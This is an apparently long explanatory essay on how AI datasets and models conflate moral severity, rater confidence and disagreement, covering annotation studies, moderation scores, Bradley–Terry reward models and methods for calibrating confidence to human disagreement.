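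Four months later, two of the annotators rescored 250 of the texts, most of which were chosen because the original scores had been far apart. The two annotators' new scores correlated 0.68 with each other, but only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores.

This isn't so surprising, because texts with widely spread scores are more likely than most to include an uncharacteristic score, and annotators don't usually repeat such a score on the same text. One annotator also thought that a run of subjective texts might have led them to look for signs of objectivity and score the next text lower. At least some of the original disagreement therefore came from inconsistent scoring, which the confidence ratings had done little to flag.

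The other test found a clearer link. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) gave five annotators a photo caption and a second statement, and asked whether, given the caption, the statement had to be true, had to be false or could be either. The same annotators later answered the same question with the photograph in place of the caption. They rated their confidence from 1 to 6 each time.

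| How the five annotators divided | Mean confidence with caption | Mean confidence with photograph |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 5.39 | 5.41 |
| Four against one | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| Three against two | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Three, one and one | 4.82 | 4.69 |
| Two, two and one | 4.75 | 4.62 |

The last two rows are based on only 4 to 11 items per column. Confidence was about 0.4 to 0.8 points lower on divided items, so disagreement did come with some doubt. But average confidence never fell below 4.6 out of 6, and Riedler and colleagues conclude that people can hold competing interpretations confidently. The averages may also hide differences within a group. A mean of 4.7 could come from five people who were all fairly sure, or from three who were certain and two who were guessing.

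The photographs also showed that extra information doesn't always settle a disagreement. With the photograph added, annotators disagreed less on 63 of the 225 items but more on 85. A picture can resolve one ambiguity in a caption while introducing another. Adding detail to an ambiguous moral story would probably have similarly mixed effects.

It's hard to know how far these results carry over to moral ratings. People may hold firmer convictions about moral questions than about whether a text is subjective, in which case we'd expect raters to be even more confident on items that divide them. But people may also feel less entitled to be sure about a moral question than about what a photograph shows.

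### Divided moral verdicts

For moral judgments, the best evidence comes from the 135 Reddit dilemmas of Chen and colleagues. Commenters had given 54,827 verdicts on them, and a dilemma's controversy is the share of its verdicts on the minority side.

To measure certainty, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rate how sure each commenter sounded on a four-point scale. A 1 meant that the commenter couldn't choose or gave conflicting verdicts, and a 4 meant a highly confident tone. The researchers counted only comments rated 4 as certain and calculated the share of certain comments on each side. On 200 test comments, the model's ratings agreed well with those of four human experts (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78), who agreed reasonably well with one another (0.69).

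When fewer than about 30% of commenters took the minority side, the majority usually sounded surer than the minority. As the split approached 50:50, either side could sound surer, so a close vote was weak evidence of how sure anyone was.

In one dilemma, someone had called a friend fat after the friend called them a twig. The vote was close, with 54% for at fault and 46% for not at fault, but only 39% of the majority sounded certain, compared with 90% of the minority. Across both sides, about 62% sounded certain, an average that hides the difference between them.

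A close vote can come from shared doubt, from opposed convictions, or from doubt on one side and conviction on the other. Neither the level of disagreement nor a single certainty score for all the raters is enough to distinguish these cases.

Certainty of tone is not quite the same as confidence, however. The model was told to treat strongly emotional words, such as "WTF", as a sign of certainty, and to give a lower certainty rating to a commenter who found the person at fault but understandable. An outraged commenter will therefore tend to get a higher certainty score than one who sees only a mild wrong, even if both are equally sure of their verdict, so the scores probably partly reflect severity.

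The comments also leave out many of the people who were most unsure. Chen and colleagues removed comments that asked for more information instead of giving a verdict. These made up about 4.5% of the labels in the larger collection they drew on. People who don't know what to think of a story are also presumably less likely to comment on it.

The experiment that followed avoids these problems because its 2,159 participants rated their own confidence. Each judged two dilemmas, and in about 55% of the 4,318 judgments, participants chose "certain", the highest of four confidence levels, before learning anything about other people's views. Yet Chen and colleagues had deliberately picked mostly divisive dilemmas, and in 105 of the 135, at least 30% of commenters had taken the minority side. Many people are evidently quite sure of their verdicts on questions that divide the public. A breakdown by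 dilemma would show whether participants were less sure about the most evenly split dilemmas.

### Learning about disagreement can change confidence

Participants then saw a summary of the Reddit verdicts and judged the dilemma again. Instead of seeing a summary, the control group picked a topic label for the dilemma before judging it again. The summaries contained no arguments or new facts about the story. A judgment counted as weakened if the person switched verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if they kept their verdict and became more confident.

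| What participants saw | Judgments that weakened | Judgments that strengthened, if not already certain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How the verdicts split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The first row is another sign of inconsistency, since some people changed their answer within minutes despite learning nothing new. The other rows show that percentages alone can raise or lower people's confidence.

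Whether people's judgments strengthened or weakened depended largely on whether they were in the majority or the minority. Among those who saw only how the verdicts split, 27.3% of judgments on the minority side weakened, compared with 7.9% on the majority side. For people who became less sure in this way, the doubt came from seeing the disagreement. One participant wrote that a nearly even split "leaves me a little uncertain either way".

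Seeing how certain others were also mattered. When participants saw only others' certainty, 18.5% of judgments weakened if the participant's own side was less certain than the other side, and 5.3% if it was at least as certain. When they also saw how opinion was split, judgments still weakened less when people who agreed with them were more certain, but greater certainty among their opponents no longer had a clear effect. This may partly explain why judgments weakened less often when participants saw both kinds of information than when they saw only the split.

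The seriousness of a dilemma had no consistent relationship with how often judgments weakened or strengthened. The analysis was exploratory and some groups had few dilemmas, but it doesn't support the idea that people hold firmer views about more serious matters.

These results show that timing matters when testing whether disagreement comes from doubt. If raters discuss an item or see how others voted before they report their confidence, their reported confidence will partly reflect the vote. It is safer to collect each person's rating and confidence before they learn what others think.

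Even this can't fully separate the two, because raters already have guesses about what other people think. Someone asked about abortion or eating meat knows the question is controversial, and may feel less sure for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues didn't test the effect of such guesses. One way to test it would be to ask raters how many people they think agree with them, then show them the real split and see whether confidence falls most among those who had expected nearly everyone to agree.

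## What does a score mean once a model has learned or produced it?

A model trained on people's ratings can learn only what remains in the training labels. Developers usually average, sort or filter the ratings first, and each step removes information. The trained model's score may then describe the act, the raters or the model itself.

### From ratings to positions in a space

MoralCLIP, which Condez and colleagues presented in June 2025, builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into points in a shared space and places each image near captions that describe it. In MoralCLIP, images and captions with the same moral content should also lie near each other.

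The labels come from ratings of photographs in the Socio-Moral Image Database. For each photograph, Condez and colleagues took the average moral rating and the average rating of its relevance to five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Averaging removes the spread of the ratings before any model is involved. The labels also don't record the raters' doubt, because nobody had asked how confident they were.

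The averages then became categories. A photograph with a relevance above 2.84 for a foundation counted as "vice" if its moral average was below 2.5, and as "virtue" if it was above 3.5. Photographs with low relevance and a middling moral average counted as "neither". Other combinations got no label for that foundation. Removing the photographs without any label left 2,401 of the original 2,941.

This step removes most of the information about severity, since averages of 1.1 and 2.4 both become "vice". Condez and colleagues hoped that leaving out borderline photographs would deal with the ambiguous ones, but the filter uses only the average. Suppose ten raters give a photograph four 1s, two 2s, one 3, two 4s and one 5. The average is 2.4, so the photograph is kept as "vice" even though three of the ten found it praiseworthy. A photograph that all ten rated 3 would be left out if it was relevant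 enough.

The remaining photographs were too few to train MoralCLIP, so Condez and colleagues used them to train a classifier, which labelled 12,599 images from two large public collections. About 84% of MoralCLIP's 15,000 training images therefore got their moral labels from a model. The classifier gives a probability for each category, but MoralCLIP's training uses only the resulting label, so the classifier's uncertainty is lost too. A captioning program wrote a caption for each image, and the caption received the same labels as the image.

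MoralCLIP then learned to match similarity to shared labels. If an image has the set of labels A and a caption has the set B, training pushes their similarity towards

2 × |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| − 1

The top of the fraction counts the labels that the image and caption share, and the bottom counts the distinct labels that either has. The target is 1 if the labels are identical and −1 if they have none in common. If the image has "harm" and "cheating" and the caption has only "harm", the target is 0. A photograph of a murder and a caption about a mild insult would get a target of 1 if "harm" were the only label for both. CLIP's ordinary training continues at the same time and may still separate the two by what they depict, but the moral training does not separate grave harms from mild ones.

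The similarity scores are also easy to misread. Training divides the raw similarity by 0.07 before comparing it with the target, so a perfect moral match corresponds to a raw similarity of 0.07. Condez and colleagues report that MoralCLIP's similarities between images and captions are below 0.1, far lower than CLIP's. The division by 0.07 seems a simpler explanation than the one they suggest, which is that MoralCLIP focuses on abstract moral content and the captions' labels are second-hand.

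MoralCLIP learned its labels. When Condez and colleagues used one image to search for others with a shared moral label, average precision was 72% with MoralCLIP, compared with 42% with CLIP. It is less clear whether the labels match people's judgments. Condez and colleagues checked the classifier against the majority judgment of new annotators on 200 images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.45 for care but only 0.02 for authority, although it had been 85% accurate for authority on photographs from the original database. The check was small, and the new annotators agreed rather poorly with one another. Condez and colleagues consider it a validation of the classifier, which is hard to accept for authority. They acknowledge that averaging "erases variation in moral interpretation", and that keeping the variation would require several, possibly conflicting,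 labels for the same image.

### Four readings of "0.8 wrong"

If a model returns 0.8 for an act, on a scale where 1 means wrong, the number could be a predicted average rating. In one task in *MM-SCALE*, models predict the average human rating of acceptability from 1 to 5. An average of 1.8 would become 0.8 if rescaled so that 0 is fully acceptable and 1 is fully unacceptable. All six models ranked the actions well, scoring at least 0.93 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking.

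A score could also be a classifier's probability for the label "wrong". Google's Gemini models come with optional filters of this kind. Google explains in *Safety settings*, a guide for developers, that the filters block content based on the probability that it is unsafe, "not on the severity of the harm". In its example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

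Third, a score may predict the share of raters who would apply a label. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments, learned from labels that recorded such shares. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a comment that 6 out of 10 raters called toxic got a label of 0.6. The toxicity values in the public Civil Comments dataset are also the fraction of raters who chose the label, according to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

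A predicted share can be far from the real one. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that Perspective scored "holy shit, you are perfect!" at 0.83, although every rater found it not at all toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and cites falling demand for a standalone tool.

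Finally, the number could be a confidence that the model states in words. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, asked the language model Qwen-3 to judge whether texts were offensive and give a confidence score. One post described a mayor as looking like "a Soy version of Justin Trudeau". Qwen-3 labelled it "normal" with a confidence of 0.95, although 60% of the annotators had called it offensive. A stated confidence is text the model generates, and it need not match how often the model is right or how many people would agree.

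The invented example below shows how far the four can differ even if a model predicts perfectly. Ten raters use a scale from 1 (not wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong).

| Output | Act 1: all ten say "slightly wrong" | Act 2: eight say "extremely wrong", two say "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Probability that the majority label is "wrong" | 1 | 1 |
| Share of raters who call it wrong | 1 | 0.8 |
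| Stated confidence in "wrong" | depends on training | depends on training |

The second and third rows can come from the same kind of classifier. If developers train it on one majority label per act, its output tends towards the probability that the majority says "wrong". If they train it on every rater's label separately, its output tends towards the share of raters who say "wrong". A user who sees only the output can't tell which training method the developers used.

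*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) describes a similar confusion across language technology. Some researchers want a model's probabilities to show when it is likely to be mistaken, and others want them to show how people's answers vary. If a model gives every answer the same probability, that could mean all the answers are plausible or that the prediction is unreliable.

### When moderation services report severity

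Some services offer a severity score. According to *Safety and content filters*, Google's cloud platform scores both the probability that a text is harmful and how severe the harm would be. In a sample output for dangerous content, the probability is 0.95 and the severity is 0.43. Google also calls the number behind the probability level a "confidence score", so the same quantity has two names.

Having both a probability score and a severity score still leaves open how to use them. When filtering is on, the platform's default method blocks a text if either score reaches the chosen level. The settings in its web console use only the probability. If the chosen level is the highest one, the default method would therefore block a text with a low probability of harm but a high severity, while the console settings would let it through.

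Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses the opposite convention from the Gemini guide. In its *Score definitions*, 0.8 is one of six possible values of a "severity score", which AWS describes as a property of the content, not the model's certainty. But it defines the score by how strongly the content matches a category such as insults or violence. A textbook example of a mild insult could match "insults" very strongly without being severe. The score looks more like a measure of how typical the content is of its category, which may or may not rise with severity.

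### How paired comparisons turn agreement into size

Some models learn from choices between two options, such as which of two answers is better, rather than from ratings. Chatbot developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers so that further training can favour the high-scoring ones.

Many reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every option a score s. The probability p that someone picks A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

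p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Solving for the gap gives the log odds of the preference:

s_A − s_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

| How people split | 50/50 | 60/40 | 75/25 | 90/10 | 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

Suppose 99% of people say that taking two biscuits from a colleague's tin is worse than taking one, but people split 60/40 on whether it is worse to help a dying patient end their life or to refuse. The gap in score between the two biscuit acts is then about eleven times the gap between the two ways of treating the patient. Yet most people on either side of the question about the patient probably think that far more is at stake in it.

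If everyone perceives the same severities with the same amount of noise, wider agreement means a larger difference in severity, as in the threshold model for vote shares. The formula misleads when people disagree because their values differ, or when a difference is tiny but very easy to see. For example, the one-biscuit and two-biscuit cases differ only in the number of biscuits, so there is hardly anything to disagree about.

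Careless answers also limit the gap that a comparison between two acts can show. If one answer in a hundred is a slip, the widest possible split is 99/1, which gives a gap of 4.6 points. Taking ten biscuits is then 4.6 points worse than taking nine, and murder is also 4.6 points worse than taking ten biscuits, because people agree on both comparisons apart from slips. If there are no slips and everyone agrees, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Developers can prevent this by penalising very large scores or stopping training early, but the largest gaps then partly reflect those choices.

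The zero point has no moral meaning either. Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between scores the same, so no particular score marks the boundary between acceptable and wrong. Two answers can have very different scores and both be terrible.

In practice, a reward model often gets only one person's choice for each pair, so a 60/40 split appears as conflicting choices across many similar pairs, but the same arithmetic applies. If an answer's score is roughly the sum of its features' effects, training will favour an answer that gets an obvious but trivial point right over one that sides with the majority on a serious, disputed question.

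Paired comparisons are still useful for putting acts in order, partly because raters don't need to share a threshold for calling something wrong. SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* describes a contest in which competitors scored about 14,000 comments by how toxic they were, and Jigsaw compared the scores with people's rankings of pairs. Das, Saha and Das (2022) point out in *Which One Is More Toxic?* that most earlier research had treated toxicity as a classification problem. Testing against rankings can show that a model scores the worse comment higher, but not that the gap between the two scores is right.

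### Measuring a model's doubt apart from its choice

Early work on moral judgment in AI mostly produced verdicts. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments and answered short descriptions of acts with phrases such as "it's wrong". Such a phrase can show how severe the judgment is, but not how many people would agree with it or how reliable it is.

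The NormLens dataset kept some information about agreement. Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, had five people judge whether an action was wrong, okay or impossible in the situation shown in a picture. After removing judgments with implausible explanations, they put the 934 situations with unanimous answers in one group and the 1,049 with two different answers in another. They excluded the remaining 230, where raters had used all three answers, from the evaluation, so the most disputed situations had no effect on any model's result.

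Many of the disagreements weren't about morality. Raters divided between "wrong" and "okay" in only 322 of the 1,049 situations. In the others, some raters thought the action was impossible.

A model's answer counted as correct if it matched any rater's answer. GPT-4, working from text descriptions of the pictures, scored 74.7% on the unanimous situations and 85.9% on the divided ones. The second score is higher mainly because two of the three answers counted as correct there, so random guessing would have scored about 67%. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was better at judging divided situations.

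Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, measured a model's doubt separately from its choice. They tested 28 language models on 687 scenarios with a clearly preferable action and 680 without one. Each scenario offered two actions, and they asked about it in six ways, using three question templates with the actions in both orders. They sampled several answers to each version and calculated how often the model chose each action.

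The study measured uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 if a model always chooses the same action and 1 bit if it chooses each of two actions half the time. It separately measured how similar the answers were across wordings. Two hypothetical models show why both measures are necessary.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | chooses each action half the time, whatever the wording | always chooses one action in three wordings and the other action in the other three |
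| Overall split | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Average entropy within a wording | 1 bit | 0 |
| Consistency across wordings | 1 | 0 |

Model A wavers between the actions, while Model B gives firm answers that depend on how the question is worded. Both would look undecided to someone who saw only the overall split. Scherrer and colleagues find models like B hard to interpret because they seem to hold definite beliefs that change with the wording.

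Most of the 28 models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some were uncertain even in clear scenarios, sometimes because of the wording. Others had clear preferences in ambiguous scenarios, and several commercial models tended to prefer the same actions. None of these measures captures severity. A model that always stops for a pedestrian and never tells a white lie would appear equally certain about both.

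Newer work applies similar tests to models that also handle images. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) alters the input without changing the moral situation, so any change in the model's verdict counts as instability. The paper describes the models' morality as fragile. *MM-SCALE* adds a graded scale but treats predicting average ratings as a preliminary check. Its harder tasks test whether a model combines evidence from text and image, and whether it preserves people's preferences between actions in the same setting.

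### Training confidence to match disagreement

In May 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed a method that trains a language model to express more confidence when people agree and less when they don't. They tested it on yes/no-style labels for sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, not on moral ratings.

The method starts from the share of annotators who chose the majority label, which runs from 0.5 to 1. In the first phase, the model learns to give a label, a short explanation and a confidence score. Texts with high agreement count more towards learning the label, so a unanimous text has three times the weight of one with a 60/40 split. Texts that annotators disagreed on count more towards learning the explanation, which should mention why people might disagree.

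The second phase uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same text, and training favours those with above-average rewards. One part of the reward is for the explanation. The other is 1 minus the difference between the model's confidence in a label and the share of annotators who chose that label. If 60% of annotators call a text offensive, answering "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6 earns the full reward of 1 for this part, and a confidence of 0.95 earns 0.65.

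The table shows the average difference between the model's confidence and the annotators' vote, using Qwen-3.

| Task | Trained on majority labels only | Also trained on explanations and confidence | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.216 | 0.158 | 0.146 |
| Sentiment | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.147 |
| Offensiveness | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.160 |

Most of the improvement came from simply including confidence in ordinary training, with a smaller gain from the rest of the method. Accuracy on the majority label also rose by one to two percentage points compared with training on majority labels alone. After training, the model labelled the post about the mayor offensive with a confidence of 0.75 and generated a note that some readers might take it as black humour.

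The case for the method is that a majority label hides how the vote split. A model trained only on such labels learns the same thing from a 3–2 vote as from a unanimous one, and tends to be overconfident on texts that people disagree about. If a model is less confident on those texts, a moderator can send them to a human reviewer instead of removing them automatically.

The main objection is that the method merges the model's confidence with disagreement among people. Suppose a model trained on thousands of similar posts can reliably predict that 60% of readers will find a new one offensive. It should report 0.6. Another model may barely be able to interpret the post and lean slightly towards "offensive". It would also report about 0.6, although its prediction is much less reliable. The score also can't fall below 0.5, so a score of 0.5 could mean either that the model can't interpret the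 text or that the public is evenly divided.

The instructions make the confusion worse because they call for a confidence score based on "the clarity and completeness of the evidence", while the reward depends on a vote. A model trained this way would express low confidence on a divisive question even if people on both sides were sure of their answers, as many were with the Reddit dilemmas.

The votes are also only a rough guide to how a larger public would divide, because most texts had three to six annotators. If 80% of all readers would call a text offensive, five randomly chosen annotators will split 3–2 in favour of "offensive" about a fifth of the time. The model would then get its full reward for a confidence of 0.6 instead of 0.8. Training on many similar texts should even out some of these errors.

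Much of the objection would disappear if developers called the output a predicted share of readers. That share is useful in itself, and people could check the prediction by asking more readers. Developers would still need to report a second number for how far off the prediction might be.

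## Do separate scales keep the three quantities apart?

In some datasets, raters answer separate questions about severity, confidence and agreement for each item. The best-known designs are from 2020 to 2022 and now look dated, but newer datasets don't always measure more. Raters for *MM-SCALE*, from 2026, gave each action a single acceptability rating.

### Asking how bad an act is and how many people agree

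*SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 short rules about everyday behaviour from crowd workers, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." Workers then labelled each rule in 12 ways. One label was the rule's judgment of the action, on five levels from "very bad" to "very good". Another was the share of people who would probably agree with that judgment, in five bands from "almost no one" to over 90%.

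The second label is perceived consensus, because workers were guessing at other people's opinions. But workers could also use it to show that they disagreed with a rule, by marking a lower level of agreement, since they had to record the rule's judgment rather than their own so that the dataset could include controversial opinions. The instructions give "It's okay to have an abortion" as an example of a 50% rule. A worker who objects to that rule might choose 50% as an honest guess or a lower band to register the objection, and anyone who later reads the label can't tell whether it records a guess or an objection.

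*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of rule to study chatbots. Annotators read a question and a chatbot's reply, wrote a rule that could explain why the reply seemed acceptable or not, and then answered questions about that rule. Two of these questions separate agreement from severity quite directly.

| Answer | What percent of people (globally) do you think agree with the rule? | How severe or serious is it when someone does not follow the rule? |
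|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody (under 1%) | fine |
| 2 | rare (5–25%) | unwise |
| 3 | controversial (about 50%) | bad |
| 4 | most (75–90%) | horrible |
| 5 | all (over 99%) | worst |

With separate scales, an annotator can record both that nearly everyone thinks you should return a borrowed pen and that keeping it is hardly serious, which a single scale doesn't allow. But the option "unwise" sounds more like a criticism of someone's prudence than a low degree of wrongness, and an annotator who expects 35% or 95% of people to agree has no band to choose.

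New annotators later labelled the rules without seeing the conversations. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.72 across the kinds of label, which Ziems and colleagues describe as fair to moderate. Krippendorff's alpha was lower for consensus and severity. Ziems and colleagues expected this, because annotators may use five-point scales differently.

Human answers correlated 0.30 with the reference answers for severity and only 0.17 for consensus, while the best language model reached 0.59 and 0.44. The model could score higher than people without understanding morality better, because a prediction of the average answer doesn't include one person's quirks. If any two people's answers correlate 0.30, a perfect prediction of the average answer would correlate about 0.55 (the square root of 0.30) with one person's answers. For consensus, the corresponding figure is 0.41.

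Annotators agreed less about how many people share a rule than about how bad it is to violate it. One likely reason is that they rarely used the lower part of the consensus scale. Ziems and colleagues had to merge "nobody", "rare" and "controversial" into one class before training their models. People who write their own rules presumably tend to write ones they think are widely shared, which leaves few differences in consensus for annotators to agree on.

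Guesses about consensus can also all be wrong in the same direction. The annotators for this dataset lived in the United States and were mostly liberal, but the question was about the whole world. Raters in both datasets didn't give their own view of the rule as a separate answer, so researchers can't check the guesses even against the other raters' opinions.

Researchers could easily fix this by asking every rater first for their own verdict and then for a guess at how many people share it. They could calculate agreement among raters from the verdicts, so measured disagreement doesn't need its own scale.

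### Votes in one dataset, severity in another

In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) counted real votes instead of asking for guesses. Their first dataset has 32,766 stories from the Reddit forum where strangers judge personal conflicts, with 626,714 verdicts on who was in the wrong. They kept the full distribution of verdicts for each story and trained models to predict it. According to Ziems and colleagues, Delphi's training data combined this dataset with the 2020 rules and several other datasets.

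Votes about who was in the wrong don't show how wrong anyone was. Lourie and colleagues point out that norms differ in importance, with saying "thank you" being good but not harming others being imperative. They therefore built a second dataset of 10,000 pairs of actions, and at least five workers judged which action in each pair was less ethical.

The disagreement and severity datasets don't contain the same items. The pairs use only short phrases taken from the stories' titles. In one story, a person closes the door in a salesperson's face, and all seven recorded verdicts are against the salesperson. A worker who saw only the phrase could easily find the act rude, so the phrase's rank wouldn't show how severe the voters found the act in the story. Each action also appears in at most two pairs, so the comparisons alone don't rank most actions against one another.

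Lourie and colleagues also addressed the ambiguity of a predicted 0.5, which can reflect either a confident forecast of an even split or uncertainty about which way everyone will vote. They had the model predict a range of possible vote shares by producing a positive number for each label. The ratio of the numbers gives the expected share, and their total shows how certain the prediction is.

| Numbers for "wrong" and "not wrong" | Expected share for "wrong" | Standard deviation of that share |
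|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 29 points |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 5 points |

In the first row, the model's prediction of how people will vote is very uncertain. In the second, it predicts an even split with some certainty. Developers can report this level of certainty as a second number alongside a predicted share of readers, but it doesn't show whether the voters themselves were sure.

### Acts that raters flag and acts that divide them

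The Moral Composition Arena, a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether a model's judgment of a person follows from its judgments of that person's individual acts. To check the materials, three annotators gave each of the 229 acts a level from −2 to +2. They also recorded some of their doubts by answering yes or no to whether the level was ambiguous.

At least one annotator flagged 33 acts as ambiguous, and the three annotators failed to agree on a level for 38. The similar totals don't show that the two groups contain the same acts. Zhang and colleagues don't report the overlap, but their other figures put limits on it.

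For 22 acts, the annotators' median level differed from the level a language model had assigned. Of these, 18 were among the 38 divided acts and 10 were among the 33 flagged acts. At most 10 of the 18 can therefore have been flagged, so at least 8 divided acts had no flag and at most 30 acts were both divided and flagged.

In the other four mismatches, the annotators agreed about the act. One of these four was off by more than one level, and nobody had flagged it. That leaves at most 3 unanimous acts among the 10 flagged mismatches, so the annotators were divided on at least 7.

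The overlap is therefore between 7 and 30 acts. If flags and disagreements were unrelated, about 5.5 acts would have both, so they seem somewhat related. But on at least eight acts, the annotators disagreed and none of them reported doubt. On at least three others, someone reported doubt that the ratings alone would not have shown, because all three annotators had chosen the same level.

However, annotators could use the flag either because the description lacked information or because they were hesitating between neighbouring levels, and the flag doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The language model's instructions also separated the quantities less clearly than the annotators' scale did. They listed the "universality" of a violation or virtue among the factors that determine its level, so a label for intensity could partly reflect expected agreement.

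The doubtful labels made little difference to the benchmark's main result. All ten models rated people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above people with two minor virtues. The average gap was 35 points on the benchmark's rating scale, or 37 when Zhang and colleagues used the human labels. But when they gave 25 people five such comparisons, the majority on each was only 56% to 72%. A researcher who used the models in place of human raters would have missed most of this disagreement.

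### Keeping track of how sure and how reliable each rater is

In *SUBJECTIVE LOGIC ENCODINGS*, Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025) propose a way to record raters' reliability, confidence and disagreement. They say a rater has low reliability if they often give incorrect or inconsistent labels, and low confidence if they feel unsure. A rater can be confident but unreliable, and raters who are perfectly reliable and confident can still disagree.

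The method turns each answer into the rater's belief in each label and an amount of uncertainty, which together add up to 1. If a rater calls an act wrong with an uncertainty of 0.2, the belief in "wrong" is 0.8 and the belief in "not wrong" is 0. The method then multiplies the beliefs by the rater's reliability and adds the amount this removes to the uncertainty.

To combine two raters with beliefs b₁ and b₂ in a label and uncertainties u₁ and u₂, the method uses these formulas:

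combined belief = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

combined uncertainty = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Each rater's belief is multiplied by the other's uncertainty, so the surer rater's belief gets more weight. In the invented cases below, both raters are fully reliable. "Fairly sure" means an uncertainty of 0.2, and "very unsure" means 0.8.

| Two raters | Belief in "wrong" | Belief in "not wrong" | Uncertainty |
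|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure, both say "wrong" | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Fairly sure, opposite answers | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Very unsure, both say "wrong" | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Very unsure, opposite answers | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

An ordinary vote count would show the second and fourth rows as the same even split. The table distinguishes them by showing disagreement as divided belief and doubt as uncertainty.

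The separation is incomplete because low confidence and low reliability both increase the uncertainty in the result. A fully reliable rater with an uncertainty of 0.2 gets the same numbers as a completely sure rater with a reliability of 0.8, so nobody can recover the rater's original uncertainty and reliability from the result alone.

The combined uncertainty also shrinks as more raters answer. It is about 0.04 for a hundred raters with an uncertainty of 0.8 each, and about the same for six raters with an uncertainty of 0.2 each. This is sensible for estimating how a population would answer, since a hundred hesitant answers contain a lot of information. But the combined figure doesn't show that each of the hundred raters was very unsure, so a researcher who wants to know that has to keep the individual answers.

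Vasilakes and colleagues knew of no real dataset that recorded confidence, reliability and disagreement together, so they tested the full method on simulated annotators. When the annotators varied in reliability, the method scored 0.80 for recovering the true labels, compared with 0.60 for a majority vote. Results on four real datasets were mixed. The method works with categories, so none of these tests involved severity, and a moral version would need a severity scale as well.

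### Mixing the answers again during analysis

Separate questions are of little use if an analysis then combines the answers. Forbes and colleagues did this in one of their plots, where they multiplied judgment scores, from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), by expected agreement scores, from 0 to 4.

| Judgment | Expected agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|
| bad (−1) | over 90% (4) | −4 |
| very bad (−2) | about 50% (2) | −4 |
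| OK (0) | over 90% (4) | 0 |
| very good (2) | almost no one (0) | 0 |

The first two rows have the same product, although one is a minor wrong that almost everyone condemns and the other is a grave wrong that divides people. The last two rows also match, which is stranger. "Murdering people is great", which Forbes and colleagues use as an example of a view that almost nobody holds, would get 0 if a worker labelled it "very good" with almost no agreement. Wearing clothes, their example of normal behaviour, would also get 0 if everyone agreed that it was OK.

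The product can be partly defended because it is roughly four times the average judgment when everyone who disagrees is neutral. This is because the agreement score is roughly four times the share of people who agree. If half of people call an act "very bad" and the rest are neutral, the average is −1 and the product is −4. If the other half call it "bad" instead, the average is −1.5, and if they call it "good", the average is −0.5, but the product is still −4 in both cases.

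Forbes and colleagues admit in a footnote that multiplying such scores is an abuse of notation, and they say the plots are illustrations rather than quantitative claims. Next to the plot of multiplied scores is one with judgment and agreement on separate axes, which avoids the problem.

Adding ratings together has a similar effect. *Moral Intensity Dimension Ratings Across Clinical Vignettes*, a supplement to a medical study, lists six ratings from 1 to 5 for each of 12 cases and adds them. The ratings include the magnitude of the consequences and the degree of social consensus. One case has graver consequences than another (4 against 3) and wider consensus (5 against 4), yet both total 22 because the second case scores higher on other ratings. In such a sum, an extra point of consensus counts as much as an extra point of harm.

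A pass mark can also hide the separate answers. Annotators for *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* rated how far each of five standards, including a moral one, applied to an item, and could flag the item as unclear. To pass, a moral item needed a median moral rating of at least 2 and flags from fewer than half of the annotators, among other conditions. This is a reasonable way to choose test items, but with three annotators, one flag wouldn't stop an item from passing, so an accepted item isn't necessarily clear to everyone.

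### When one question affects the answer to another

Raters can mix the quantities even if the analysis keeps them apart. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which raters labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. When the two questions were on separate screens, raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech if that question came first and 39.3% if it came second. When both questions were on one screen, the figure was 41.3%.

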